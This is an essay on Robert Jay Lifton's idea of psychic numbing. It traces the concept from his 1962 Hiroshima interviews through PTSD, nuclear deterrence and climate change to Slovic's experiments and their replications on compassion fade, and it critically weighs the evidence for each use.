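# Psychic numbing: Robert Jay Lifton's concept from Hiroshima to AI extinction risk

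## What Lifton found among the survivors of Hiroshima

Psychic numbing is a diminished capacity or inclination to feel, brought on by overwhelming death or the threat of it. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1926–2025) developed the concept from his 1962 interviews with survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and later applied it to people who had never been near a bomb. He was puzzled that these people knew nuclear weapons could kill everyone, yet most of them felt little about it and did even less to respond. In an interview for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he said that people had taken in the world-ending power of the hydrogen bomb and then suppressed the knowledge with a good deal of psychic numbing. Other writers have since used the idea to explain muted responses to climate change, distant massacres and warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction.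 All these uses build on the Hiroshima interviews, so it matters what Lifton heard there and how much of the concept he inferred.

### The 1962 interviews

Lifton, a former military psychiatrist, was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. He stayed to do six months of research and described its design in an essay for Partisan Review (1970). He interviewed seventy-five survivors (*hibakusha* in Japanese) intensively, taping most of the conversations. He drew about half at random from an official list and chose the others because they had been active over the years in the problems the bomb left behind. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they ranged from shopkeepers, peasants and housewives to physicists and writers.

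To generalize from these individuals to "the survivor", Lifton looked for "shared themes", the images and reactions that recur from one person to the next. He held that any shared experience is universal (it engages needs all humans have), cultural (a particular people lives it in its own way) and historical (it belongs to its moment), and he thought psychologists neglected the last of these. Lifton (1970) went on from the interviews to study the groups survivors had formed, their leaders, and the writers, painters and film-makers who had tried to come to terms with the bomb. Finally, he compared the hibakusha with survivors of Nazi persecution, medieval plague, natural disaster and ordinary bereavement.

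Lifton's method can identify reactions that survivors shared, but it is poorly suited to estimating how common those reactions were. Half the people in the sample had a public stake in the subject, and all of them were looking back over seventeen years. Because they had all lived through the atomic bomb, the interviews alone also cannot show which reactions were specific to that weapon and which would have occurred in any burned city.

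Lifton's terms changed as he wrote up the study. In *Psychological Effects of the Atomic Bomb in Hiroshima* (1963), published in the journal *Daedalus*, he used "psychic closing-off" for survivors' immediate shutting down of feeling during the disaster. In his book *Death in Life* (1967), "psychic numbing" became the general term, with closing-off as its acute form. Sources disagree about the book's date because the New York edition is dated 1967 and the London edition 1968.

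### How feeling shuts down

In *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age*, Lifton (2001) divided the survivors' "lifelong immersion in death" into four stages. The first was the moment of the blast, when so many people were dying that death seemed to be everywhere. The second was acute radiation sickness, which caused bleeding, fever and further deaths within days or weeks. The third was leukaemia and other cancers, which appeared years or decades later. The fourth was the permanent identity of a hibakusha, which for many included a feeling of being as if dead.

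Lifton interviewed a history professor who had looked down on the city from Hijiyama Hill. In *The Wisdom of Survivors*, Lifton (2009) recalled him saying "Hiroshima didn't exist," and then again, "Hiroshima just didn't exist!" The professor was describing more than a great many deaths, because the place where anyone might have mourned them was gone too. A physicist told Lifton that everything had seemed dark, including his own body, and that he had thought the world was ending. Neither man speaks of pity or grief in the lines Lifton quotes, though the professor's shock is plain.

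Lifton argued that survivors closed off emotionally without deciding to. Their senses kept working, but they lost the emotional response to what they perceived. In an interview with Lifton by Michigan Public (2023), the questioner recalled a survivor who could still smell the corpses and cremations nearly twenty years later. Lifton expressed the unspoken logic of this closing-off as "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place," in a passage that the critic Alvarez (1970) quoted. The wording is Lifton's reconstruction, not necessarily something any survivor thought.

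The inference fails, but it serves a purpose as a defence. The bomb had turned people into passive objects, and a person who feels nothing has at least kept it from changing him inwardly. He is spared the full sense of his own helplessness. In exchange, he temporarily gives up part of his sense of reality to avoid losing all of it. Lifton called this a "reversible form of symbolic death", which the survivor undergoes to escape a permanent physical or psychic death.

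Psychic closing-off becomes harmful when it fails to reverse. A defence that helps a survivor through an hour among corpses also dulls their responses to the living if it lasts through twenty years of marriage and work. Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist at Hiroshima University, had pointed out to Lifton in 1962 that the disaster had no clear end for survivors, who feared that they might fall ill and die at any time. This continuing fear is a plausible reason why closing-off would harden into lasting numbness. But injury, exhaustion and radiation sickness can also leave a person flat and listless, and interviews held seventeen years afterwards cannot establish how much of the early blankness was a psychological defence and how much was physical.

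Numbing was only one of the themes Lifton drew from the interviews. He also described the *death imprint*, the images of dying that the survivor retains; *death guilt*, over having lived when others did not; and *formulation*, a term he took from the philosopher Susanne Langer for the struggle to find significance in what happened. The death imprint keeps death in the survivor's mind, while numbing removes the feeling attached to it, and a survivor who arrives at a formulation may stop being numb altogether. Lifton told Michigan Public that people who undergo very great trauma "either close down or open out". Ichiro Moritaki, whom Lifton interviewed in 1962 and later held up as an example of survivors' wisdom, seems to have opened out. He was a philosopher of ethics who had supported Japanese militarism until the bomb severely injured him and blinded him in one eye. He became a leading opponent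 of nuclear weapons and sat in silent protest before the city's cenotaph whenever any nation tested one. So the book does not portray a population that had stopped feeling. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books would have moved even further from psychiatry than Lifton did, and thought the interviews were clear evidence of an experience that was "religious, metaphysical".

Lifton also thought he had become numbed himself. After the first interviews he was anxious, unable to sleep and preoccupied with images of death. Within days the anxiety lifted and he could work through his questions calmly. Truthdig's *The Examination of Evil*, a review of his memoir, reports that he compared this involuntary detachment to the kind a surgeon needs before a delicate operation. The episode matters to his theory because he had only heard the bomb described. If descriptions are enough to cause numbing,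 it can occur in people far from any disaster. But habituation would explain his calm about as well, without any symbolic death, since most people who hear a dozen terrible stories in a fortnight react less to the twelfth than to the first.

By the 1980s Lifton was using the term much more broadly. In *The Psychology of Genocide*, the last part of his book on the Nazi doctors, he described numbing as an interruption in the mind's constant making and remaking of images. The term now covered everything from the everyday blocking of excessive stimuli to extreme reactions in "death-saturated environments", in killers as well as victims. Examples of such a broad category can nearly always be found, but the Hiroshima interviews support a much narrower concept, a loss of feeling in people surrounded by the dead.

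### Into the diagnostic manual

Numbing entered official psychiatry through the Vietnam War. From late 1970, Lifton and a fellow psychiatrist, Chaim Shatan, helped to organise "rap groups" in New York, where veterans talked about the war with professionals present. The 1968 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual had no code for combat stress. *Our Hearts and Our Hopes are Turned to Peace* (Bloom, 2000) recounts that hospitals therefore diagnosed such men with depression, paranoid schizophrenia or character disorders. Robert Spitzer, who headed the task force for the next edition, had no plans to add a diagnosis for war neurosis. When Shatan learned this, he turned to other psychiatrists who had studied war and genocide, including Lifton, according to Psychotherapy Networker's *The Politics of PTSD*.

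The American Psychiatric Association adopted post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 1980. One criterion was numbed responsiveness to the external world, or reduced involvement with it, beginning some time after the trauma. A marked loss of interest in activities counted as a sign. In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview he gave a year before his death, Lifton said that Shatan did most of the coordinating and that he himself contributed what he had learned from the veterans and from Hiroshima.

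Lifton was one of several contributors to the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A 1956 West German law offered pensions to victims of Nazi persecution who had lost at least a quarter of their earning capacity. The evaluating doctors initially rejected more than half of the claims, often arguing that a healthy person would have recovered and that the claimant must have been troubled beforehand. In *Post-Holocaust Trauma and the Creation of PTSD* (2019), the historian Dagmar Herzog argues that the long fight against these rejections did much to establish the premise of PTSD, that events alone can do lasting damage to a healthy adult mind. *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11* emphasizes the psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz's clinical research on "stress response syndromes" and the role of women's rights campaigners.

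The criterion is also narrower than Lifton's concept. It applies to a person whose responsiveness has declined since a recognisable trauma. It therefore recognises numbness in survivors as a clinical symptom, but gives no clinical support to the claim that people are numb to a catastrophe that has not happened, because they have no earlier state against which a clinician could measure a decline.

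### The researchers who came before

Lifton wrote in his memoir that when he reached Hiroshima "no one had attempted a comprehensive psychological study" of what had happened there. In *Nuclear Minds*, the historian Ran Zwigenberg (2023) calls this "not entirely correct". Within weeks of the attack, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to ask residents, from a prepared form, what they had thought about the atomic bomb. Kubo surveyed survivors through the 1950s. The psychiatrist Konuma Masuho spent most of a decade studying their symptoms, for which he favored physical explanations such as head injury and radiation damage to the nervous system.

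Their aims all differed somewhat from Lifton's. The American teams wanted to learn about morale under bombing and how to protect their own cities. Kubo wanted survivors' opinions heard in the cause of peace, and treating their distress came second. Konuma had learned in his training to distrust purely psychological explanations. Zwigenberg argues that these men saw the suffering but used it for other purposes or classified it differently, at a time when psychiatrists anywhere seldom thought in terms of trauma. He warns against looking back at their work and concluding that they failed to spot PTSD.

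Some of them had felt the numbness themselves. Zwigenberg (2023), in *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”*, a shorter account of the same research, quotes Alexander Leighton, the psychiatrist who led the survey team in Hiroshima, on "an emptiness that seemed to reflect the city". Kubo, whose mother, wife and eldest daughter had been exposed to the bomb, said he was so shocked on his first visit afterwards that he "could not even shed a tear". In 1962 he had also described to Lifton something close to the pattern Lifton later named. He said survivors seemed reasonably calm, even when they talked about bomb tests, until some stimulus brought out great anxiety.

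Lifton's claim to have found a gap in the research is therefore only partly true. He was the first to make the survivors' lasting mental injury the centre of a large study, and his terms for it came into wider use. But others had studied the subject before him, and he knew little of the Japanese work. If anything, the reports from Leighton and Kubo support his findings, since neither man was trying to confirm Lifton's theory when he came to the ruined city.

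More serious criticism came from Japan after the book's translation in 1971. Some social workers who cared for hibakusha were grateful for the book. One of them, Yokoyama Teruko, said it had been "like a bible" to her when there were no manuals. But several prominent activists were hostile. The poet Kurihara Sadako objected that Lifton had interviewed survivors without offering them treatment, just as the American commission studying radiation in the city had offered them none. Akiba Tadatoshi, later mayor of Hiroshima, accused him of portraying survivors as "living corpses" eaten up by guilt. Zwigenberg thinks the Japanese title, roughly "Life within Death", encouraged that reading. The sociologist Ishida Tadashi admired parts of the book but argued that survivors overcame their suffering by turning from drift to political resistance, and that Lifton had missed this.

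Ishida's own 1977 survey did not support his thesis. Most of the hibakusha who answered said they found meaning in their families and children, and only a few mentioned politics. He kept to his thesis anyway, arguing that those few were the ones who mattered. The respondents did not quite fit either the psychiatrist's or the activist's picture of a survivor.

Many hibakusha have continued to resist the psychological account of their suffering. In 2004 a commission in Nagasaki proposed giving benefits, but not hibakusha status, to people outside the officially recognised zone who suffered psychiatric effects from experiencing the bombing. Activists and survivors protested because they wanted recognition as victims of radiation, and in 2009 the authorities dropped memory of the bombing from the criteria for psychiatric care. The dispute concerned legal status as well as how survivors understood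 themselves, so the protest can't be read simply as a rejection of Lifton's ideas.

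## Numbing as an explanation of public acceptance of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by convincing the enemy that it would bring a devastating one in return. A government that relies on it must be prepared to kill millions of people, though it hopes never to do so. Americans have lived under this policy for decades, mostly without visible distress, and Lifton thought their calm had something in common with the loss of feeling he had seen in Hiroshima.

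Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) traces the comparison through Lifton's writings from 1964 onwards. Lifton set it out at length in *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with Richard Falk, a Princeton law professor. Lifton wrote the half on psychology and Falk the half on politics. Lifton's half grew out of his 1982 Massey Lectures, according to E.T. Sharp's review of the book.

### From survivors to people who had seen nothing

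The hibakusha had closed off their feelings among corpses, but most Americans in 1982 had never seen a nuclear explosion, so Lifton had to explain how merely knowing about one could overwhelm them. He began with "imagery of extinction", his term for the mental picture, new since 1945, of humanity ending by its own technology. People knew from plagues and wars that thousands can die at once, but they could still expect others to live on. Lifton held that this expectation helps people accept their own deaths. He called it symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through one's children, one's work or nature itself. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) gave the example of people who make wills and buy life insurance because they can picture the world going on without them, whereas nobody has any experience from which to picture a world without humans.

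People who can neither face this loss nor do anything about the missiles feel helpless. On Lifton's account, they deaden their feelings to go about "business as usual". They still want protection and look for it in the weapons themselves, a dependence Lifton called *nuclearism*. John Connery (1983), a Jesuit who reviewed *Indefensible Weapons* for *The Linacre Quarterly*, wrote that Lifton found this inconsistent, because people entrust their security to ever more of the weapons that first undermined it.

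The argument is weakest when it extends from the survivors, or hibakusha, who faced more than they could bear to feel, to people such as Americans, who had seen almost nothing of nuclear war. Someone who has never seen a burned city may feel little about nuclear war simply because it is remote, without having suppressed any feeling. Lifton thought inexperience made numbing easier, but inexperience alone could produce the same lack of feeling.

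Connery raised a different objection. Symbolic immortality is not what Christians traditionally mean by immortality, and believers who expect to survive death personally do not need the human race to continue in order to be immortal. He agreed that the prospect of extinction would affect anyone profoundly. But if Lifton is right about why that prospect is so hard to bear, firm believers in an afterlife should have less distress to numb.

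Lifton argued that seven illusions help to sustain nuclearism: limit and control, foreknowledge, preparation, protection, stoic behaviour under attack, recovery, and rationality. The illusion of limit and control is the belief that two sides could fight a small nuclear war and stop before it became a large one. This belief makes the weapons seem usable, but stopping would also depend on an enemy who was under nuclear attack. The illusion of recovery is the belief that somebody would rebuild the destroyed cities. In his 2024 interview with Crawford and Evangelista, Lifton recalled that the strategist Herman Kahn would answer warnings about the loss of a city with "Well we'll build a new city." But rebuilding a city depends on help from other cities, which a general war might also destroy.

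The public seems to have given up several of these beliefs without becoming much more active. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reports that 68 percent of Americans in the early 1950s thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. The share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent by 1983, and people had come to believe that such a war could not stay limited. Lifton himself thought most Americans were losing these illusions when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that Lifton called a single "grand illusion" replacing the others. If most people expected to die in a nuclear war and still did nothing about it, false reassurance can't have been the main reason for their inaction.

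Falk offered a more political explanation. As Connery summarises him, American governments had tried since 1945 to keep a nuclear advantage and had bypassed the democratic process to do so. Officials calmed objectors by pointing to the Soviet threat, which Falk thought they deliberately exaggerated. Sharp adds that using nuclear superiority abroad brought more secrecy at home. On this account, people may be passive because their government has shut them out, whether or not they are numb.

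Falk also doubted that activism based on fear would be enough. He wanted people to see the human race and the world as one, and to treat war itself as the enemy. In the meantime, he would have accepted a strictly defensive policy with perhaps ten nuclear weapons. Connery found this worldview vague and the number of weapons simplistic, and thought the book grossly underestimated the Soviet threat.

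### The 1956 panel on "human effects"

Governments have sometimes tried to manage public feeling about nuclear war. In early 1956 the National Security Council and the Federal Civil Defense Administration set up a panel to find out whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. Lifton wrote about the panel in 1987, drawing on the work of the historian William Vandercook, because psychiatrists and other physicians had taken an active part in it.

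The Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development, in its *Report to the President and the National Security Council* (1956), warned that an attack causing about 50 million casualties might end in "national disintegration". The panel thought that the government had made the relevant information available without making people understand it, so the scale of the damage would overwhelm them psychologically. It recommended a long programme of "involvement", in which officials and local leaders would draw more and more citizens into discussing national security and preparing for an attack.

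In the passages Lifton quotes, they wanted "calm deliberation" and fewer images of disaster. They feared that dwelling on annihilation would make most people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost", and so weaken support for policies that ran a substantial risk of nuclear war. They also hoped that a nuclear disaster "might become the opportunity for resolute survivors". Lifton saw this as professionals trying to impose "nuclear normality", a definition of mental health under which the sensible person stays calm and prepares.

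He was right that the panel wanted to manage fear to protect a policy. But the report's summary, which the State Department has since published, is more mixed than his quotations suggest. The members wanted the public to know more about nuclear weapons. They expected greater awareness to restrain leaders from starting a general war, though more in some countries than in others, and they thought an involved public would be more supportive of efforts to prevent war. They also advised the government to test their judgements as it went along.

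The government never carried out the programme, and there was little enthusiasm for it anywhere. Vandercook commented that it may be impossible to convince people that the threat of annihilation is an opportunity. The panel's advice therefore can't explain why the public was calm, and in the late 1950s the public was not especially calm. In 1959, according to Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named war, particularly nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. That December the civil defence director, Leo Hoegh, complained to the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film in which doomed Australians choose suicide over death from radioactivity, was "very harmful" because it left people feeling hopeless. These officials worried about too much public feeling, and the record of their efforts is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the public felt.

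### Doubling among weapons planners

Numbing might explain why a citizen ignores nuclear weapons, but planners think about the weapons every working day. Lifton used *doubling*, a concept from his study of Nazi doctors, to account for the planners. A person who doubles forms a second, partly separate self that does work the ordinary self would find intolerable. Lifton called a strategist's second self the "nuclear weapons self".

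Numbing removes feeling, whereas doubling adds a second self that has its own loyalties and can be energetic, even idealistic. The planner keeps his conscience but transfers it to the weapons programme, so he sees building the weapons as his duty and feels no guilt about their purpose. Lifton thought that group pressure and a shared picture of Soviet evil and American good encouraged this process, and that money and prestige also helped. He insisted that he was not equating strategists with Nazi doctors, only applying a mechanism that could occur in many situations.

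The 1987 essay reports no interviews with strategists, however, and a planner who sincerely believes that deterrence prevents war has little guilt to escape, so he would not need a second self. The vocabulary of the job may also give planners some of the protection from guilt that Lifton attributed to a second self. Boyer points to the many acronyms in nuclear planning and to weapons with names like Minuteman, Davy Crockett and Hound Dog, which bring to mind American history or popular slang more readily than burning cities.

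### Imagining the real

Lifton thought people could break through numbing by taking in the facts of a threatened catastrophe, which he called "imagining the real", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Martin Buber. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group in which he was active, held meetings in different cities to help people do this, describing what would happen in a nuclear war. In an interview excerpted in *Robert Jay Lifton On Nuclearism and Oppenheimerism* (Mitchell, 2023), Lifton recalled that members called these meetings "bombings". The doctors told audiences that they would like to patch them up afterwards, but that the medical facilities would be gone and everyone in the room would probably be dead. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which took the same message abroad, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

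Lifton believed that the physicians' message had reached the Soviet leadership. In *Robert Jay Lifton on Psychic Numbing and the Warning from Ukraine* (2022), a conversation with the writer James Carroll, he said that Yevgeniy Chazov, the cardiologist who headed the Soviet delegation, systematically passed the physicians' papers to his friend Mikhail Gorbachev. Lifton thought the papers could have been a major source of Gorbachev's views on nuclear weapons. But Lifton took part in the movement and had every reason to think well of it. Even if he was right, this was a case of experts persuading one leader, which tells us little about whether a numbed public had recovered its feelings.

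*The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war shown on American television in November 1983, gave psychologists a better chance to see what vivid images do. Fiske found scores of studies of its effects. People spent more time thinking about nuclear war, but the extra attention faded after several weeks. They grew more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival, and some became more worried. Viewers and non-viewers alike reported more hopelessness and less desire to survive, probably because the press coverage was so heavy. Studies repeatedly found no change in opinions on arms control or defence spending, and no flood of letters reached the White House or Congress. Some people did ring a toll-free number or contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. A study of an earlier documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also found more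 anxiety and no effect on policy preferences.

Vivid images can therefore bring back some feeling for a while without producing much action. The film tested only part of Lifton's cure, because it didn't discuss policy or suggest anything viewers could do, whereas the physicians were campaigning for disarmament. Fiske concluded that frightening messages must come with a course of action that people think they can carry out and expect to work. This supports Falk's doubt about relying on fear. By 2022 Lifton too was calling for enough fear to prompt people to act but not enough to overwhelm them.

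### Numbness or a reasoned choice

Defenders of deterrence rejected the idea that they were psychologically ill. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group argued that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope". The group agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, but thought some risk of it was unavoidable and considered drastic disarmament a "form of atomic escapism". In his Commentary essay *Anti-nuclear fantasies*, Patrick Glynn complained that Lifton and Falk stressed psychological ills and rejected the facts of security. He thought they blamed the United States and excused the Soviet Union, and he pointed out that politics had so far prevented anyone from using the weapons. If these critics are right, a calm citizen may have weighed the risk and accepted it. Calling that citizen numb assumes that nobody whose feelings were intact could accept the risk,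 which is the point in dispute.

Lifton replied that the preparations for total self-annihilation were themselves abnormal, and that a healthy person would try to change them. He called the Harvard book "intellectually and morally scandalous", and saw its tone of calm authority as another attempt to make an abnormal situation look normal. He later called this "malignant normality". Asked in 2024 about the long period without nuclear use, Lifton conceded that nobody knows exactly why it has lasted, but suggested that peace movements and the memory of Hiroshima may have contributed more than deterrence.

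I don't think this reply gets him out of the circle.

Whether deterrence is more dangerous than the alternatives depends on the chance of accidents, what the Soviet Union intended and how disarmament would have gone, and a theory of numbing can't settle any of that. Lifton had relied on "nuclear winter", the prediction that dirt and debris from a nuclear war would block the sun and kill plants and people worldwide. When new findings in 1986 raised questions about it, he wrote in a note in the 1987 essay that the psychological issue was not whether anyone could prove it, since the other effects of a nuclear war were bad enough to justify the idea of a "nuclear end". But because his theory is built on extinction, it still depends on whether extinction is likely.

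The objection does not rule out a narrower claim. People can have good reasons for supporting deterrence and still feel nothing about the deaths it threatens, and this lack of feeling may stop them from noticing if those reasons no longer hold. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure people's feelings separately from their opinions on policy.

### What surveys and protests show

Many studies in the 1980s examined public reactions to the threat of nuclear war. Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies going back to 1945, several of them unpublished. Most were surveys of adults, with some student questionnaires and a few experiments. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and those in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. They expected utter destruction and did not expect to survive. Yet most people seldom worried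 about nuclear war, and although 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, most took no political action.

Some survey evidence fits Lifton's account well. When telephone interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content and focused more on material damage than on human suffering. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talk almost entirely about the suffering. However, Fiske wondered whether a telephone survey might encourage abstract answers.

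Her explanation of the inaction is much more ordinary than Lifton's. Antinuclear activists thought about the issue often and believed that citizens could influence the government. Most other people did neither, and most people do little about politics beyond voting, if that. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she concluded that from this point of view the gap between horrific beliefs and muted responses was "not at all surprising". *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* compares a survey of 140 adults on the arms race with one of 140 adults on the environment. In both, activists differed from inactive people in perceived threat, knowledge, moral responsibility, social influences and confidence that their tactics would work. If much the same things separate activists from everyone else on both issues, there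 is less need for a special explanation of nuclear inaction.

The lack of political efficacy that Fiske describes is close to the helplessness in Lifton's argument. Lifton treats it as a painful feeling that people refuse to face, while Fiske allows that it may be an accurate judgement of how little one citizen can achieve. She also warned that psychologists who worry about nuclear war may wrongly assume that everyone else shares their urgency and has suppressed it. The surveys aren't enough to settle which view is right, partly because joining a movement may itself give people a sense of efficacy. Clinicians had found deep fear in some individuals, but these were not typical of the population. In-depth interviews with a representative sample might have distinguished buried fear from an absence of fear, but Fiske noted that this research apparently had not yet been done. According to Princeton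 SPIA (2026), psychologists did not take stock of the field again for almost four decades, until Fiske and others published *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

Changes in public concern over time are harder for Lifton to explain. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war as the most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. In 1969, 63 percent listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems and only 2 percent listed nuclear war. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in 1964, and the group disbanded. Meanwhile, the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty, which still allowed underground explosions, than in the five years before it. Boyer objects that psychic numbing can't fully account for such swings, since the threat that supposedly causes it was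 present throughout.

Boyer instead attributes the decline in fear to changing circumstances. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, and he grants that the decline had "a certain rational basis". Underground testing took fallout out of the news. Promoters of nuclear power improved the atom's image, and deterrence theory gave people hope that the arms race would end in a stable balance. Vietnam then absorbed the public's attention and the activists' energy. Boyer still accepts numbing as a tendency that the political climate can encourage or counteract, which seems about right, but he uses the climate to explain when fear declined.

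The mass protests of the early 1980s showed that the nuclear threat does not reliably leave people unable to respond. Lifton did not claim otherwise, and he said that antinuclear movements help people break out of numbing. But then both apathy and protest count in his favour. To show that the protests broke through numbness, he would need evidence that the protesters had been numb before and that their feelings returned before they acted. Fiske's review suggests that the movement may instead have given people a way to act on an opinion they already held. Support for a mutual freeze had held firm since 1945, and activists' attitudes and feelings were only somewhat stronger than other people's.

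There were signs of fear even in years when the public seemed calm. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. They clearly had not forgotten the bomb, though a brief fright doesn't prove that they had been suppressing terror all along. In Carroll and Lifton's published conversation, Carroll asked about the long periods of complacency between peaks of nuclear anxiety. Lifton answered that the image of nuclear holocaust had never left people, and that complacency is "never as great as it may appear".

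## Later uses for climate change and mass killing

Lifton turned to climate change late in life and was past ninety when his short book *The Climate Swerve* (2017) appeared. In it, he compared global warming with the nuclear threat and argued that psychic numbing had weakened people's response to both. In a Truthdig review of the book, the climate scientist Curt Stager explains that numbing can make it harder to limit the warming or adapt to it. Lifton distinguished denial, a way of coping with fear or uncertainty, from "climate change rejection", the wilful stance of some politicians and pundits.

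In practice the term had become very loose. In *The Climate Swerve*, another review of the book, Zaller describes numbing as playing down a danger through wishful thinking. One of his examples is the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that more carbon in the atmosphere would on balance be "enormously beneficial". But a person can believe this without any loss of feeling. The comparison with Hiroshima is also weaker for climate change than it was for nuclear war. As Stager notes, climate change is gradual and unintended, a result of people living as usual, and its worst effects will fall on later generations. Most people have had no sudden encounter with death to numb themselves against, and may have just got used to the news.

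Lifton was still hopeful. He borrowed the word "swerve" from the literary scholar Stephen Greenblatt to name a growing awareness of the danger, which Lifton (2018) described as a state of mind that can lead to action. He attributed this awareness to people's experience of more climate disasters, the prospect that energy companies would have to leave fuel they had paid for in the ground, and a growing sense that putting profit before the common good was an outdated ethic. In 2017 he said, in *This Bill Moyers Interview Will Give You Hope*, that resistance to climate truths was "giving way to an embrace of them". Activists explained the change differently. Waging Nonviolence's *The ‘climate swerve’ didn’t just happen* (2014) credits the work of movements as well as psychology. Boyer similarly argued that politics explains the timing of nuclear fear better than numbing does. Stager liked the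 book but wanted more references to current research on climate psychology.

### Slovic's curves

The psychologist Paul Slovic had by then made numbing measurable in experiments. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) studied "psychophysical numbing", in which each added death, or each added life saved, counts for less as the total grows. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with physical stimuli. An extra candle noticeably brightens a room lit by one candle but hardly changes a room lit by a hundred. Sensation often follows a power function, ψ = kφ^β, where φ is the size of the stimulus, ψ is how strong it seems, k is a constant and β is usually less than one.

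In a footnote, they distinguished their term, psychophysical numbing, from Lifton's. Psychic numbing is emotional and helps survivors and rescue workers cope. Psychophysical numbing is more like a limit of perception, and may stop people from appreciating the consequences of their actions.

If people valued every life equally, a graph of felt importance against the number of deaths would be a straight line, and 200 deaths would matter twice as much as 100. Under psychophysical numbing, the line climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Slovic later added a curve that rises and then falls, so that people care less about a large group than about a few victims or even one. Psychologists call this compassion fade or compassion collapse.

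Suppose, purely for illustration, that felt value is the square root of the number of deaths (β = 0.5). The first 100 deaths then have a felt value of 10. Another 100 on top of a million add √1,000,100 − √1,000,000, or about 0.05, which is 1/200 as much. The million deaths still have a felt value of 1,000, so a larger disaster always feels worse than a smaller one under this curve, and only the falling curve allows it to feel less bad.

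Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on the death tolls of wars in which the exponent β was 0.32. They write that a war with nine times the deaths would seem about three times as large, although 9^0.32 is closer to two. When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, which made the relationship almost linear. Because the effect nearly disappeared when the wording changed, it can't come from a fixed limit on how much people are able to care.

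### Refugee camps and a girl called Rokia

In their first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country and to compare aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. In these pairs, the students compared each water programme with a roads programme and a jobs programme, but not with the other water programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, their average preference was 0.45 for helping the small camp and −0.20 for helping the large one. When asked directly at the end, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 42 percent had no preference.

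In the second experiment, 162 students rated eight scenarios one at a time. In each, a plane with water-purifying equipment could keep about 1,500 sick people alive every day. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time to small camps but 59 percent of the time to large ones. (The analysis left out the 17 percent who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

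The questionnaire may have encouraged this big difference. Each scenario stated how much of the camp's need the plane would meet. The share might rise from 5 to 50 percent in a small camp, and from 5 to 7 percent in a large one. The students then rated the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp", and a small camp as a whole does benefit more.

A third experiment in the same paper shows how much the format matters. Most of its 165 participants thought that a treatment for a common disease had to save more lives than a treatment for a rarer one to deserve the same $10 million grant. But when they saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most gave the top rank to the one that would save the most.

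In one of the four studies in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 159 people on a Pennsylvania campus earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about millions of Africans short of food, and a third group read both. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 after the statistics and $1.43 after both, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average by almost a dollar.

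People may have held back because a few dollars seemed like a "drop in the bucket" against hunger on that scale. To avoid this problem, Small and colleagues had another 165 people either do arithmetic or describe their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the letter. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had described their feelings, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly differed between the two groups. The researchers concluded that calculation weakens sympathy for an individual, and that sympathy for a statistic is hard to create.

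One of their own results fits poorly with the idea of numbing. In a study of 121 people, those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. But their feelings predicted their giving better (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other conditions), at least when they had not first been taught about the bias. So people who read the statistics may have felt nearly as much but acted on those feelings less.

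### What the replications left

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two refugee-camp experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The second experiment, with the planes, replicated twice, once with a clearly smaller effect than the original. The first gave the opposite result in all three attempts, as participants preferred to save lives that made up a smaller proportion of the camp. They suggest several possible explanations, including whether people judge options one at a time or side by side, people's ideology and knowledge, and a wish to put their own country first.

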